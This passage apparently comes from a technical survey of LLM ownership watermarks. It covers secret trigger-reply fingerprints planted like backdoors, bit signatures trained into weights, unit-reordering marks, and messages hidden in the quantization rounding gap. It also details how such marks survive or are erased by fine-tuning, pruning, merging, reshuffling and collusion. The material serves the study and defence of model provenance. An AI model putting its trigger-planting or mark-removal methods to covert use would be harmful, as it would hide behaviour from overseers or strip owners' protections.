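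The calculation assumes that an unrelated model matches 1% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, the probability of five or more matches rises to 2.6 in a thousand, almost 1,900 times as high. The owner therefore has to measure the rate by sending the same questions to models that certainly lack the mark. This measurement matters most for natural questions because, as Wu and colleagues note, unrelated models may share public knowledge and give identical answers. For example, one secret pair in Scalable Fingerprinting, a scheme by Nasery and others, is the question "What is the official language of Germany?" and the slightly off answer "Deutsch", which another model could also give.

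Russinovich and colleagues assumed that an unmarked model would match the expected reply by chance 1 time in 1,000, because the rate they measured was below that. They didn't use 1 in 256, even though the expected replies come from a list of 256, because an unmarked model can write anything. At 1 in 1,000, the probability of two accidental matches out of ten is 4.5 in 100,000, compared with about 67 in 100,000 at 1 in 256.

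Sun and colleagues were more cautious. They estimated an upper limit of 2.95% from unmarked models and calculated that a claim needs about 22 matches out of 100 to keep false accusations below 1 in 1,000. They used a general inequality that gives a safe but loose bound, whereas the binomial formula above would require only ten matches.

"Mark Your LLM" assumes a rate of accidental secret replies instead of measuring it. Its published p-values, some as small as 10^−600, correspond to 200 test prompts and an accidental rate of 1 in 10,000. Such small values shouldn't be taken literally, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. In the weakest result for a trigger, the model gave the secret reply to 36 of 200 prompts, which would have a probability of about 1 in 10^33 even if the accidental rate were 1%.

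These formulas all treat the questions as independent trials. That assumption would fail if several questions shared the reply "Sure" and the model tended to open every answer with it. A scheme that uses one reply for every secret input is especially prone to this problem, unless the reply is very unlikely, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning can leave a trigger in place

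Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the new training examples more probable. Suppose one small step, of size η, trains the model to give reply y′ to input x′. Its effect on the secret reply y to the secret input x is approximately

Δ log p(y | x) ≈ η · ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y′ | x′)

Each ∇ stands for a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect that log-probability. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the two replies depend on largely different weights, the sum is close to zero and the secret reply stays about as likely as before. The secret reply becomes less likely if the changes that raise the new reply's probability tend to lower the secret reply's. Ordinary training data almost never pairs the secret input with a different answer, so it rarely if ever directly teaches the model to respond differently.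 *Echoes of ownership* (2026) relies on the same point for models that take both images and text, pairing an altered image with a rare question and answer.

Only the whole input has to be rare. In "Instructional Fingerprinting", the full secret strings did not occur in the data later used for fine-tuning, although their individual characters did. The paper reports that it helps to train the model only on the reply, not on the string itself. A model trained to predict the string also learns to predict its opening tokens, which are much more common in ordinary text than the full string. With this change and a more conversational prompt, all the secret pairs survived in 11 of 12 fine-tuning tests, and 75% survived in the other. In an earlier version that also trained on the strings, only 32% to 44% survived on average in the same four models.

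However, a rare trigger does not always protect a watermark from fine-tuning. The paper also tested a single rare token, "cf", as the trigger, and fine-tuning completely erased the watermark in ten of eleven models. This is probably because such a short input gives the model too little to associate with the reply. All inputs also share the same weights, so small side effects of training on other inputs can add up over thousands of steps.

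### Durability in tests

"Mark Your LLM" planted its trigger in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and then continued their training in ways that users commonly do. Continued pre-training used a million samples of web text, and instruction tuning used the Alpaca dataset of 52,000 instructions. In some tests, a further stage trained the model on human preferences. Llama 2 7B gave the secret reply to 33.0% of the test prompts before this training, 18.0% after full continued pre-training, and 33.5% after instruction tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 82.5%, 33.5% and 75.5%. All these rates are far above chance, whereas the same pre-training erased the distilled text watermarks in the study.

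A low reply rate means the owner has to ask more questions. At a rate of 18%, the 20-question test described above would reach five matches only about 28% of the time. With 200 questions, the owner could expect 36 matches.

"CTCC" compares its two-turn trigger with "Instructional Fingerprinting" and Chain & Hash after LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly. The table gives the percentage of secret inputs that still produced the right reply after training on each dataset, in that order.

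| Scheme | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 75 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Chain & Hash | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| CTCC | 41.1 / 90.5 / 96.8 | 100 / 77.9 / 100 | 100 / 93.7 / 100 |

Pruning produced a different ranking. When the researchers removed 20% of Llama 2's weights at random, CTCC kept 90.5% of its replies, Chain & Hash 30% and Instructional Fingerprinting none. When they chose the weights by estimated importance instead, CTCC kept 65.3% and Chain & Hash 70%.

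When the marked Llama 2 was merged with WizardMath, a related model trained for mathematics, all the marks weakened as the marked model's share fell. Chain & Hash failed even when that share was 80%. Instructional Fingerprinting lasted longer in simple merges but failed under TIES, a merging method that discards small or conflicting weight changes. CTCC did better than both.

The zeros for Chain & Hash contradict the results of its inventors, Russinovich and colleagues, who counted how many attempts an owner would need for a 99% chance of two correct replies. After fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, the worst case needed 270 attempts and every other case needed 35 or fewer. The way each team inserted the watermark may explain part of the difference. Russinovich and colleagues train on many variants of each question, with random tokens before and after it, while "CTCC" describes its version of the scheme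 as using only ten question-and-reply pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested six schemes in 2026, including their own PROSE. They recorded only whether each scheme's full ownership check passed, and a check that requires two matching replies out of ten is easier to pass than one that requires most of them to match. On Qwen2.5-3B, PROSE and CTCC passed after fine-tuning on each of four datasets. Instructional Fingerprinting passed on three of the datasets, Chain & Hash on two and Scalable Fingerprinting on none. After 50% pruning, PROSE and Chain & Hash passed on all three models tested, while CTCC failed on two.

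The sixth scheme, by Gloaguen and colleagues, passed after only one of the four fine-tuning runs. It had passed every time in their own tests, including after fine-tuning on French conversations. But Sun and colleagues attached the mark to mathematics questions instead of French. Mathematical answers probably leave less choice of words, and Gloaguen and colleagues had already found that subjects with little choice require more questions. The choice of trigger may therefore matter as much as the scheme.

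Watermarks triggered by natural requests can also weaken when the model is modified. Li and colleagues initially recovered their Python mark in nearly 100% of attempts, but after further fine-tuning the average fell to 38.9%, with results between 7.3% and 83.6%. A conventional trigger phrase averaged 30.4% after fine-tuning. After merging, the averages were about 68% for the Python mark and 44% for the phrase. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made little difference to the Python mark.

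These comparisons call for caution because each team found its own scheme the most durable overall and may have tuned its rivals' schemes less carefully. Most of the tests also use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Still, the evidence suggests that a well-planted trigger often survives instruction tuning and light pruning, though an owner cannot count on this without testing the particular model. Deliberate attacks are harder to survive, and Nasery and colleagues (2025) defeated ten such schemes when the model's host was hostile.

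### Triggers that fail, misfire or leak

A trigger can fail even if nobody has changed the weights. Companies usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each user's message. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a short system prompt naming the company behind the service stopped Instructional Fingerprinting from working on Llama 3.2 1B in all five of their attempts, though it had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Russinovich and colleagues found that Chain & Hash failed on every model they tested when the system prompt was an instruction to talk like a pirate. After they added a variety of system prompts to the training data, the model gave the secret replies to random strings, the more conspicuous kind of trigger, with a probability above 99%, and to natural questions with an average probability of 82.8%.

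The opposite error is giving the secret reply to an input that isn't secret. In the tests in "Instructional Fingerprinting", the Llama 2 13B model never gave the hedgehog reply to normal inputs, but after fine-tuning on Dolly, it gave that reply to 35.7% of inputs that resembled the secret ones. Such errors puzzle users and make the trigger easier to guess. In the tests in "CTCC", Instructional Fingerprinting produced secret replies to 2.4% of ordinary inputs, and Chain & Hash to up to 10%.

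CTCC did not misfire on any of 5,000 inputs from Dolly, but this was an easy test because its trigger needs two turns and Dolly consists of single instructions and answers. It also did not misfire in 200 natural conversations, though with a sample of that size the true misfire rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. People do contradict themselves in conversation, and a popular service handles millions of conversations, so its owner would need a much larger test.

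Every check also risks revealing the secret inputs. To verify a model, the owner has to send them to the company under suspicion, and may have to show them to the other side to convince a court. "Mark Your LLM" warns that a mark is easy to remove once someone knows the trigger, and calls for ways to verify the mark without exposing the trigger. Chain & Hash increases this risk because its claimant must present the questions, the list of replies and the hash function. An owner can plant several independent sets and disclose one at a time, but each public dispute uses up one set.

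Rule-based triggers are more robust here, because if one contradiction becomes known, the owner of a CTCC-marked model can write another. "DNF" offers the same advantage. But the rule itself can still leak. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew that French was the trigger could block all French questions, although the service would then lose its French-speaking users. Sun and colleagues say that an opponent who watched many checks over a long period might work out some of their patterns.

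A leaked trigger can also embarrass the owner. Li and colleagues point out that someone could put it after an offensive question, so that the fixed, harmless reply looks like agreement.

### Ordinary text carries no mark

The main limitation of a trigger-based watermark is that it does not appear in text generated without the trigger. "Mark Your LLM" therefore treats triggers as suitable for detecting a copied model but not for detecting generated text.

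Schemes that use a whole subject as the trigger are a partial exception. A French essay from the model watermarked by Gloaguen and colleagues contains extra green tokens, and an answer to a mathematics question from a PROSE model may end in a telltale pattern. But both schemes detect the watermark by pooling many answers, up to 1,000 in one scheme and 100 in the other, and text on other subjects carries no signal.

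The same limit applies when someone trains a new model on a marked model's answers instead of copying its weights. If those answers contain no secret replies, the new model cannot learn them. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked teacher and varied the share that came from mathematics questions. When that share was 5%, 57 of 100 test answers showed the PROSE patterns, above the threshold of 22. The other five schemes failed at every share they tried.

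## Signatures written into the parameters and read back from them

An owner who writes a signature into a model's parameters before release can later look for it in the file of a suspect model. This check doesn't rely on secret questions, so a hostile host cannot hide the signature by filtering prompts. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed such signatures for image classifiers. Later schemes for language models differ mainly in where they put the signature and how they recover it after someone has changed the model.

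### Training a bit string into the weights

Uchida and colleagues arrange the weights of one layer as a list w. The key is a secret matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the signature. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in row j and adds up the results:

s(j) = Σ X(j, i) · w(i)

The bit is 1 if s(j) is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. With weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 and a row of 1, 1 and −2, the sum s(j) is −0.5, so the bit is 0. To turn it into a 1, the first two weights have to rise or the third has to fall. A real row covers hundreds of weights, so each one needs to move only slightly.

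An unmarked network spells a random string. The owner therefore trains the network to spell the signature while it learns its ordinary task, by minimising

L = L(task) + λ · L(bits)

L(bits) = −Σ [b(j) · log σ(s(j)) + (1 − b(j)) · log(1 − σ(s(j)))]

Here b(j) is the desired bit, and the function σ converts s(j) to a number between 0 and 1. L(bits) is large when many sums have the wrong sign. The matrix X stays fixed, and only the weights change.

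With λ = 0.01, Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into a small classifier. The watermarked network misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for the same network without a signature. They also tried altering the weights of a finished network without training it on images, but the weakest alteration that embedded every bit correctly raised the error rate to 10.57%. Joint training works better because many different sets of weights perform about equally well in a large network, and the extra term moves training towards one that also encodes the signature.

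To check a suspect model, the owner needs X, the signature and the suspect model's weights in that layer, but not the original model. The signature should have fewer bits than w has numbers. Embedding 2,048 bits in 1,152 numbers raised the error rate to 8.93%.

### How many bits have to match

An unrelated model should match each bit of a random signature with a probability of one half. With p = 0.5, the binomial formula used for secret questions gives the chance of at least k matches among n bits as

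P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.5^n, summed from i = k to n

Suppose 90 of 100 bits agree. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose which 90 bits match, and 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, possible strings. The probability of exactly 90 matches by chance is therefore 1.4 in 10^17, and the probability of 90 or more is 1.5 in 10^17. But an unrelated model would match 60 or more bits about 3% of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation.

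A damaged signature can still be strong evidence. Uchida and colleagues wrote a second signature over the first, using a different key, and this flipped 30.9% of the original 256 bits in the smallest layer they tested and 0.4% in the largest. Even in the smallest layer, about 177 bits matched, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion times.

An owner who gives every customer a different signature has to account for the number of comparisons when calculating the probability of a false match. If the owner checks a suspect model against a million 100-bit signatures, the probability that any of them matches in at least 90 places by chance is about 1.5 in 10^11.

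The calculation also assumes that the owner fixed the key before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could draw a random X, read the bits from somebody else's network and reverse the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. The new key would then produce the claimant's exact signature, although nobody had marked the network. Owners can rule this out by depositing the key with a third party before releasing the model.

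### Nudging the weights of a quantized model

Quantized models leave less room for a signature because each weight is a small whole number. In *EmMark*, Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) tested an earlier method, SpecMark, which makes very small changes to many weights. They recovered none of its bits after the weights were converted back to whole numbers. Their own scheme adds 1 to a chosen weight to encode one value of a bit and subtracts 1 to encode the other.

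The choice of weights matters for quality. Changing a weight from 6 to 7 alters it by 17%, while changing it from 1 to 2 doubles it. EmMark gives each weight W in channel i a score, and lower scores are better:

S = 0.5 · 1/|W| + 0.5 · max(A) / (A(i) − min(A))

A(i) measures how strongly channel i responds in the full-precision model. The first term favours large weights, which a change of 1 affects least. The second favours channels that contribute most to the model's answers, so that an attacker who tampers with them also damages the model. The scheme excludes weights already at the highest or lowest level, then uses a secret seed to pick the final positions from a pool about 50 times larger than needed.

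In the 4-bit version of OPT-2.7B, a small open model, random placement raised perplexity from 14.61 to 27.88, while EmMark left it at 14.61. Zhang and Koushanfar normally write 40 bits into each 4-bit layer, which gives 7,680 bits across the 192 layers of this model. They could write up to 100 bits per layer before quality fell.

The verifier subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights at the secret positions. This requires the suspect model's weights, the original quantized weights, the responses of the full-precision model, the seed and the signature.

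To simulate an attack, Zhang and Koushanfar changed up to 500 randomly chosen weights per layer and still recovered more than 99% of the signature. But each layer has millions of weights, so random changes would rarely hit a marked one. In a harder test, the attacker knew the selection method but not the seed or the exact settings. After 300 changes per layer, more than 95% of the signature remained and the model was nearly useless.

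They did not test fine-tuning or pruning. They argue that pruning breaks a model that is already compressed, and that users normally fine-tune a quantized model by adding a small LoRA module and leaving the stored weights unchanged. The second argument would not apply to a user who converts the weights back to higher precision and trains all of them.

### Reordering and rescaling

A signature read from fixed positions can be disrupted by reordering the network's hidden units, which doesn't change the output. A feed-forward layer in a language model multiplies its input by a matrix W1, applies a simple function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix W2. Each hidden unit consists of one column of W1 and the corresponding row of W2. If someone swaps two columns of W1 and the corresponding rows of W2, the layer adds the same terms in a different order and produces the same output.

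Rescaling has a similar effect. A user can multiply one output of a normalization step by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10. Both changes leave the model's behaviour intact but put different numbers in the positions that the owner checks.

Uchida and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They average the weights over all the filters (the image-network counterpart of hidden units) in the marked layer, so the order of those filters does not matter. But reordering the filters in the preceding layer still rearranges the averaged list and scrambles the bits.

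*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses these function-preserving changes as the watermark. For each block of the model, the owner prepares 256 random orders of its units and stores one byte by choosing one of them. With two choices in each of 32 layers, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model holds 64 bytes, or 512 bits, enough to give every recipient a different identifier. Inserting the mark took 3.5 seconds and required no training.

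To read a byte, the owner applies each of the 256 orders to the original weights and picks the order that brings them closest to the suspect model's weights. Verification therefore requires both models and the list of orders. The marked model should behave exactly like the original, but computers round their sums, so the order of addition slightly changes the output. The most likely next token changed in fewer than 2% of cases, even when the researchers combined reordering with two kinds of rescaling and rotation.

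The method is easy to defeat on purpose. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient who knows about it can shuffle the units again without reducing the model's quality. The owner could still show that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it.

### Matching algorithms and error-correcting codes

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, also store the mark in the order of units, but make it harder to scramble. Their detector pairs each column of the suspect's matrix with a different column of the original so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. It therefore does not have to try every order that the owner has ever used. They prove that this finds the correct order whenever the smallest distance between two original columns is more than twice the largest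 change to any column.

Rescaling would change these distances, so the detector first scales every row of both matrices to the same length. Another change that preserves the model's function multiplies the query matrix, which an attention layer uses to compare tokens, by an invertible matrix and cancels the effect in the key matrix. The detector avoids this problem by reading the order of the attention heads from the value matrix. Luan and colleagues applied both changes ten times to each marked place in six models and recovered every order correctly.

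An error-correcting code protects against reshuffling. It expands a short identifier into a longer sequence of symbols, so that the owner can recover the identifier even if some of them are lost. Llama 3.2 1B has 33 places to store a symbol. With n places and an identifier of k symbols, the code can repair E undetected errors and S detected ones as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k

A detected error does half as much harm as an undetected one because the decoder can ignore the damaged symbol. For this model, k is 1, so the limit is 32, and the owner can recover the identifier from a single intact place if the damage to the other 32 is detected. Detection is very likely because the scheme uses only a tiny share of all possible orders, so a random shuffle almost never produces another valid one. Each tested model could carry at least 10 million identifiers.

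The removal test was fairly easy to pass because each trial left one of the 33 places in Llama 3.2 1B intact. Luan and colleagues shuffled the other 32 in two million trials, and the code repaired the damage every time, as the formula predicts. When they shuffled all 33, they could never recover the identifier, but they never got somebody else's identifier either. A recipient who has written a program to shuffle one place can shuffle all of them with little extra effort. The code therefore protects well against partial damage and false accusation, but not against a determined recipient who understands the scheme.

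### A separate key for each recipient

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, base the signature on a quantity that function-preserving changes leave alone. If someone multiplies the query matrix Q by an invertible matrix B and adjusts the key matrix K to compensate, the two changes cancel in the product:

(QB)(B⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The owner combines this product with the embeddings of some secretly chosen tokens to get a set of reference vectors. The owner then picks 50 other tokens and alters 5 to 20 numbers in each one's embedding. The aim is for each altered embedding, rearranged with the recipient's secret key, to give zero when multiplied by the reference vectors.

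Later changes to the model shift the result away from exactly zero, so the detector compares it with the results from random rearrangements. It counts a token as a match if the secret key's result is among the smallest 20%. In one setting, Guo and colleagues require 30 matches out of 50. A wrong key would produce ten on average and would reach 30 about 7 times in 10 billion. Across 100,000 recipients, the probability of any false accusation is about 0.007%, if the tokens behave independently.

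The verifier needs the suspect model's embeddings and first attention layer, the original embeddings, the token positions and every recipient's key. The detector uses the original embeddings to undo any reordering. The scheme has no string of bits to read out, but identifying one recipient among 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information.

### Collusion between recipients

Giving each recipient a different signature lets recipients find the marks by comparing their copies. Suppose three customers hold quantized models marked in different places, and one weight is 5 in two copies and 6 in the third. They can infer that the third copy is marked there. If they take the majority value for every weight, they remove almost all of the marks.

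Simple averaging works less well against reordered copies. Unit 1 in one copy may correspond to unit 700 in another, so averaging the copies position by position mixes unrelated units and probably ruins the model. The recipients would first have to match up the corresponding units. But they have little reason to cooperate, since each could scramble the mark without the others' help.

Guo and colleagues hide their marks by adding noise to the embeddings of unmarked tokens, so that comparing two copies no longer reveals which positions are marked. They then averaged up to eight copies and searched the result for each recipient's key. For Llama 3 8B, they identified all eight recipients in one setting and fewer in others. Detection became harder as more copies were combined, because averaging dilutes each recipient's mark. If an owner has thousands of customers, a leaked copy could combine more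 than eight.

### Bits in internal representations

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the signature in the hidden states that the model computes when it recalls particular facts, so the signature does not depend on individual weights. The method uses one fact for each bit, such as that Paris is the capital of France, with preference given to facts that the model already predicts with high confidence. For each fact, it generates two random directions at right angles, one for 0 and the other for 1.

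The owner then edits the weights so that the hidden state for "Paris" at a chosen layer aligns more closely with the direction for the desired bit, while the model still answers "France". To read the bit, the owner runs the suspect model on the same fact and checks which direction the hidden state is closer to. The owner needs access to the suspect model's internal activations, the secret facts and the directions, but not the original weights.

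Dai and colleagues use 64-bit signatures by default and tested up to 1,024 bits. Longer signatures do more harm, shifting scores across 15 benchmarks by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512. These scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so the shifts would be about 2 and 6 percentage points. Dai and colleagues call them negligible, but the owner of a commercial model might not accept a 6-point shift.

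They also propose that an owner should claim a model only if every bit matches, which is stricter than necessary. A rule that allowed up to six errors in 64 bits would tolerate some damage from fine-tuning, and the probability of a chance match would still be only about 5 in a trillion.

Reordering the embedding dimensions could still be a problem. If someone does this and adjusts the other weights to match, the dimensions of every hidden state are reordered too, and the secret directions no longer line up with them. An owner who kept the original weights could probably restore the order with a matching algorithm. SEAL's main tests do not include reordering.

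### Recovery after ordinary changes

The table shows how much of each signature researchers recovered after common modifications. The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked against each other. The SEAL figures come from reading hidden states directly, with signatures of 64 to 512 bits.

| Scheme | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | All 256 bits | All bits at 65% pruned, 254 at 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
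| Zhang and Koushanfar | Not tested | Not tested | Mark added after quantization | Not tested |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 100% of bytes | 100% at 50% pruned | 99.4–100% at 3 bits | Not tested |
| Luan and colleagues | Every identifier | Every identifier at 70% pruned | Every identifier at 2 bits | Not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | 32–50 of 50 tokens match | Nearly 100% detection at 10% pruned | 100% detection at 8 bits, 84–100% at 4 | Not tested |
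| Dai and colleagues | Up to 0.63% of bits wrong | Not in main tests | Up to 0.36% wrong at 8 bits | Up to 0.95% wrong |

Signatures stored in the order of units are the most durable of those in this section. Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding change the values of the weights but do not make one unit resemble another, so the matching algorithm can still pair each unit with its original. Luan and colleagues ran 78 tests on six models. Only one test damaged a stored order, and the code repaired the damage. The identifiers remained readable even after the heaviest fine-tuning, on 100 million tokens, which severely harmed the models.

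The evidence on merging is much thinner. Luan and colleagues expect it to disrupt their mark. Dai and colleagues did test it, but they combined 70% of the marked model with 30% of a fine-tuned version of it. Both models carried the signature, so the good result doesn't show what would happen in a merge with an unmarked related model. Their default fine-tuning was also limited, changing only layers 5 to 10. In a further test, they fine-tuned the layers containing the mark and still read every bit correctly.

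### Access to the suspect model

All these schemes need white-box access, which a company hosting a stolen copy is unlikely to grant. Fernandez and colleagues expect owners to find a leaked model on a public site or to obtain it through legal channels, but a court may want other evidence before it orders a company to hand over the weights.

SEAL is a partial exception, because it also has a query mode. Before release, the owner records how each secret direction shifts the logits of a small set of tokens. The owner later requests the same logits from the suspect service and corrects for changes caused by fine-tuning. In one test across five models, this correction cut the error rate from 4.7–15.6% to at most 1.6%. But a host can block the check by returning only finished text instead of the logits.

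None of these signatures is designed to leave a signal in the text that a model writes. Reordering, for example, cannot mark the text because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The signatures therefore do not carry over to a new model that a rival trains on the marked model's answers. Dai and colleagues list distillation among the attacks that SEAL survives, but in their test the marked model was the student, learning from another model, so its own weights could still be inspected.

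## Marks hidden between full-precision and quantized weights

Zhang and Koushanfar's signature changes selected weights of a quantized model by a whole rounding step, and only someone who has the model file can read it. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* changes weights by less than half a step. Quantizing the model removes these changes, but anyone who runs it at full precision sees their effect. In one example, a marked copy of GPT-Neo, a small open model, answered an ordinary prompt with a notice ending "You have activate the watermark!" At INT8, which stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, the same model continued the prompt normally.

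Li and colleagues envisioned a developer publishing the marked weights together with code that runs them at INT8. Users who run this code get a working model of slightly lower precision, but anyone who loads the full-precision weights, for example to fine-tune them, sees the notice instead of an answer.

### The rounding gap

INT8 quantization treats the weights one row at a time. If C is the largest absolute value in a row, a weight w becomes the whole number

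q = round(127 · w / C)

The step between neighbouring values is C/127, so in a row whose largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005. A weight of 0.0512 is 10.24 steps, which rounds to 10. Converting 10 back gives 0.050, so rounding loses 0.0012. Li and colleagues rely on this loss because it prevents anyone from rebuilding the exact full-precision weights from the quantized ones.

Any weight between 0.0475 and 0.0525 would round to 10. Li and colleagues use a slightly narrower range, 0.4 steps on either side of the whole number, which here is 0.048 to 0.052. The weight can take any value in this range without changing the INT8 model, as long as C stays the same. If the largest weight in the row grew from 0.635 to 0.762, the step would become 0.006, and 0.0512 would be 8.53 steps and round to 9. The method therefore keeps C fixed in every row.

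Such small movements can change a model's behaviour only if their effects add up. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1, and each input's weight moves by 0.002. If the movements are in random directions, they mostly cancel and the total typically changes by about 0.2. If training sets every direction, the total can change by 20. Ordinary rounding errors are close to the random case, which is why quantized models still work.

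### Training the message inside the gap

Li and colleagues call their method interval optimization. It works as follows:

1. The owner quantizes the original model and records the whole number for each weight and the value of C for each row.
2. The owner converts each whole number, plus and minus 0.4, back to full precision. This gives the range for that weight.
3. The full-precision model processes a training text, and the owner computes a loss that is large when the message is unlikely.
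4. The owner moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, but keeps it within its range.
5. The owner repeats steps 3 and 4 until the message appears reliably.

The printed formula for step 4 takes the larger of the gradient and the size of the range, which would force big movements. This is probably a misprint, since the surrounding text describes a limit on movement.

They compared this method with two simpler ones, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts drawn from Wikipedia, medical research and creative writing. The first, direct training, changes the weights without restriction. The second, rollback, does the same but then restores the original value of any weight whose whole number in the quantized model has changed too much.

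| Model | Method | Message at full precision | Ordinary text kept at INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Direct training | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Rollback | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Interval optimization | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA 7B | Direct training | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA 7B | Rollback | 0% | 100% |
| LLaMA 7B | Interval optimization | 81% | 100% |

Direct training fails because it pushes weights past their rounding boundaries, so the INT8 model learns the message too. Rollback has the opposite problem because it undoes changes that would help teach the message. If a training update would move the example weight from 0.0512 to 0.053, which is 10.6 quantization steps and rounds to 11, a strict rollback rule returns the weight to 0.0512, where it contributes nothing to the message. Interval optimization lets it move as far as 0.052. Li and colleagues tried rollback thresholds from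 1 to 63 and kept the best. The rolled-back weights still ended up well away from their original values, so a lack of movement doesn't explain the failure. Rollback more likely fails because it removes parts of a change that works only as a whole.

With interval optimization, the quantized marked model has exactly the same weights as the quantized original, so the owner knows without running a benchmark that the mark doesn't reduce quality at INT8. No trigger-based watermark guarantees this.

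The 81% success rate for LLaMA rises to 100% if the owner tries five samples and needs only one to contain the message. This is about what we would expect from independent attempts, since all five would fail only once in about 4,000 cases. One message in five samples is enough to warn a user but not to prevent use at full precision, because 19% of the responses did not carry the message.

### Secret inputs and the reversed version

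The message can also depend on a secret input, as in an ordinary trigger-based watermark. Li and colleagues first used a whole type of text as the trigger, training GPT-Neo to show the message for 200 Wikipedia passages and to behave normally otherwise. The message appeared for 86% of those passages but for only 24% of new Wikipedia passages, so the model had mostly memorised the examples instead of learning to recognise Wikipedia text. The false alarm rate on other texts was 2%. Allowing five attempts raised the rate on new Wikipedia passages to 72%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 11%.

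A fixed string of nonsense characters worked much better. GPT-Neo showed the message every time it received the string and never when it received normal text. Li and colleagues note that owners may differ on whether inputs similar to the trigger should also reveal the mark. An owner who wants to control exactly when the mark appears would prefer the fixed string.

In the reverse design, the full-precision model behaves normally and the quantized copy carries the mark. The owner first trains the message into both versions, then trains it out of the full-precision model while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value, so the quantized model doesn't change. With a fixed trigger on LLaMA, the quantized model gave the message 81% of the time, and the full-precision model produced ordinary text in every case. On data from outside the training domain, the figures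 were 85% and 99%.

Li and colleagues suggest that the reversed version may be more practical. It helps with ownership checks because it puts the mark in the quantized copy of the model, which many people run to save memory.

### The numerical format as a switch

Li and colleagues' claim of greater control is true in one sense. The numerical format determines whether the mark appears, and the developer knows in advance that the INT8 version will not show it.

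*Have You Merged My Model?* confirms that the switch also works on Llama 2 7B Chat. The message appeared in 98% of 200 responses at full precision and in none at INT8. The INT8 version refused 78% of 50 harmful requests, the same as the unmarked model, and solved 16% of 50 school mathematics problems, compared with 18% for the unmarked model. At full precision, the marked model refused only 6% and solved 2%, because it printed the message instead of answering.

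But whoever runs the model chooses the format, so the original version is nearly useless in an ownership dispute. A company that runs a stolen copy at INT8 serves exactly the same weights as the quantized original, so no query could reveal the mark. If it ran the copy at full precision, it would see the notice before its customers did. The mark can still warn or obstruct a user.

Quantizing the model, which many users do anyway, removes the message, though switching to an ordinary decoder does not. Other marks in the weights are less sensitive to quantization. Gloaguen and colleagues found that trained-in text watermarks largely survive 8-bit and 4-bit quantization.

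Li and colleagues also expect the message to appear with other quantization methods, but all their tests use the same INT8 method. At lower precision, the message would probably disappear in many cases. If the example row used 4-bit numbers from −7 to 7, the step would be about 0.09. The watermark moves a weight by less than 0.005, so at most about one weight in twenty would round differently from the original. The mark should be safer at higher precision. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart, so around 16 of them fit between 0.048 and 0.052.

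A user can also break the switch by accident. "Have You Merged My Model?" combined the marked model with WizardMath using DARE, which randomly discards some of each model's differences from a shared base model and enlarges the rest to compensate. Doubling a shift from 0.4 steps to 0.8 would move the weight across its rounding boundary. In these tests, the message appeared at INT8 too. When the marked model's share was half or more, the models merged with DARE and TIES refused at most 6% of harmful requests and solved at most 6% of the mathematics problems.

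### Erasing the message

In their introduction, Li and colleagues argue that a mark in the quantization gap is difficult to wash off by fine-tuning. Their own test contradicts this. They continued training the marked models on ordinary text and then counted how often the message appeared at full precision:

| Version | Same texts as in planting | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Message for every input | 0% | 2% |
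| Message after a trigger | 8% | 15% |

Fine-tuning is especially likely to remove the version without a trigger, because the marked model gives the message in reply to every prompt and each ordinary training example trains it to reply differently. A trigger avoids most of this conflict, which may explain the slightly higher rates. Many conventional triggers still survive fine-tuning better. One plausible reason is that this mark consists entirely of tiny changes to the weights, and further training can move the weights out of their ranges.

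Li and colleagues reply that further pre-training might harm the model, so the watermark would still protect the original. They did not measure this harm, since their erasure test records only how often the message appears. The marked model is also almost useless at full precision, so further training can do little damage there. The retrained model should instead be compared with the INT8 version, which the user already has.

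The merging tests provide some indirect evidence. Six merged models kept at least 70% of both the chat model's refusal rate and WizardMath's mathematics score. At full precision, the message appeared in at most 22.5% of their responses. One of them, with an 80% share of the marked model, refused 74% of harmful requests, solved 40% of the mathematics problems and showed the message in 17.5% of its responses.

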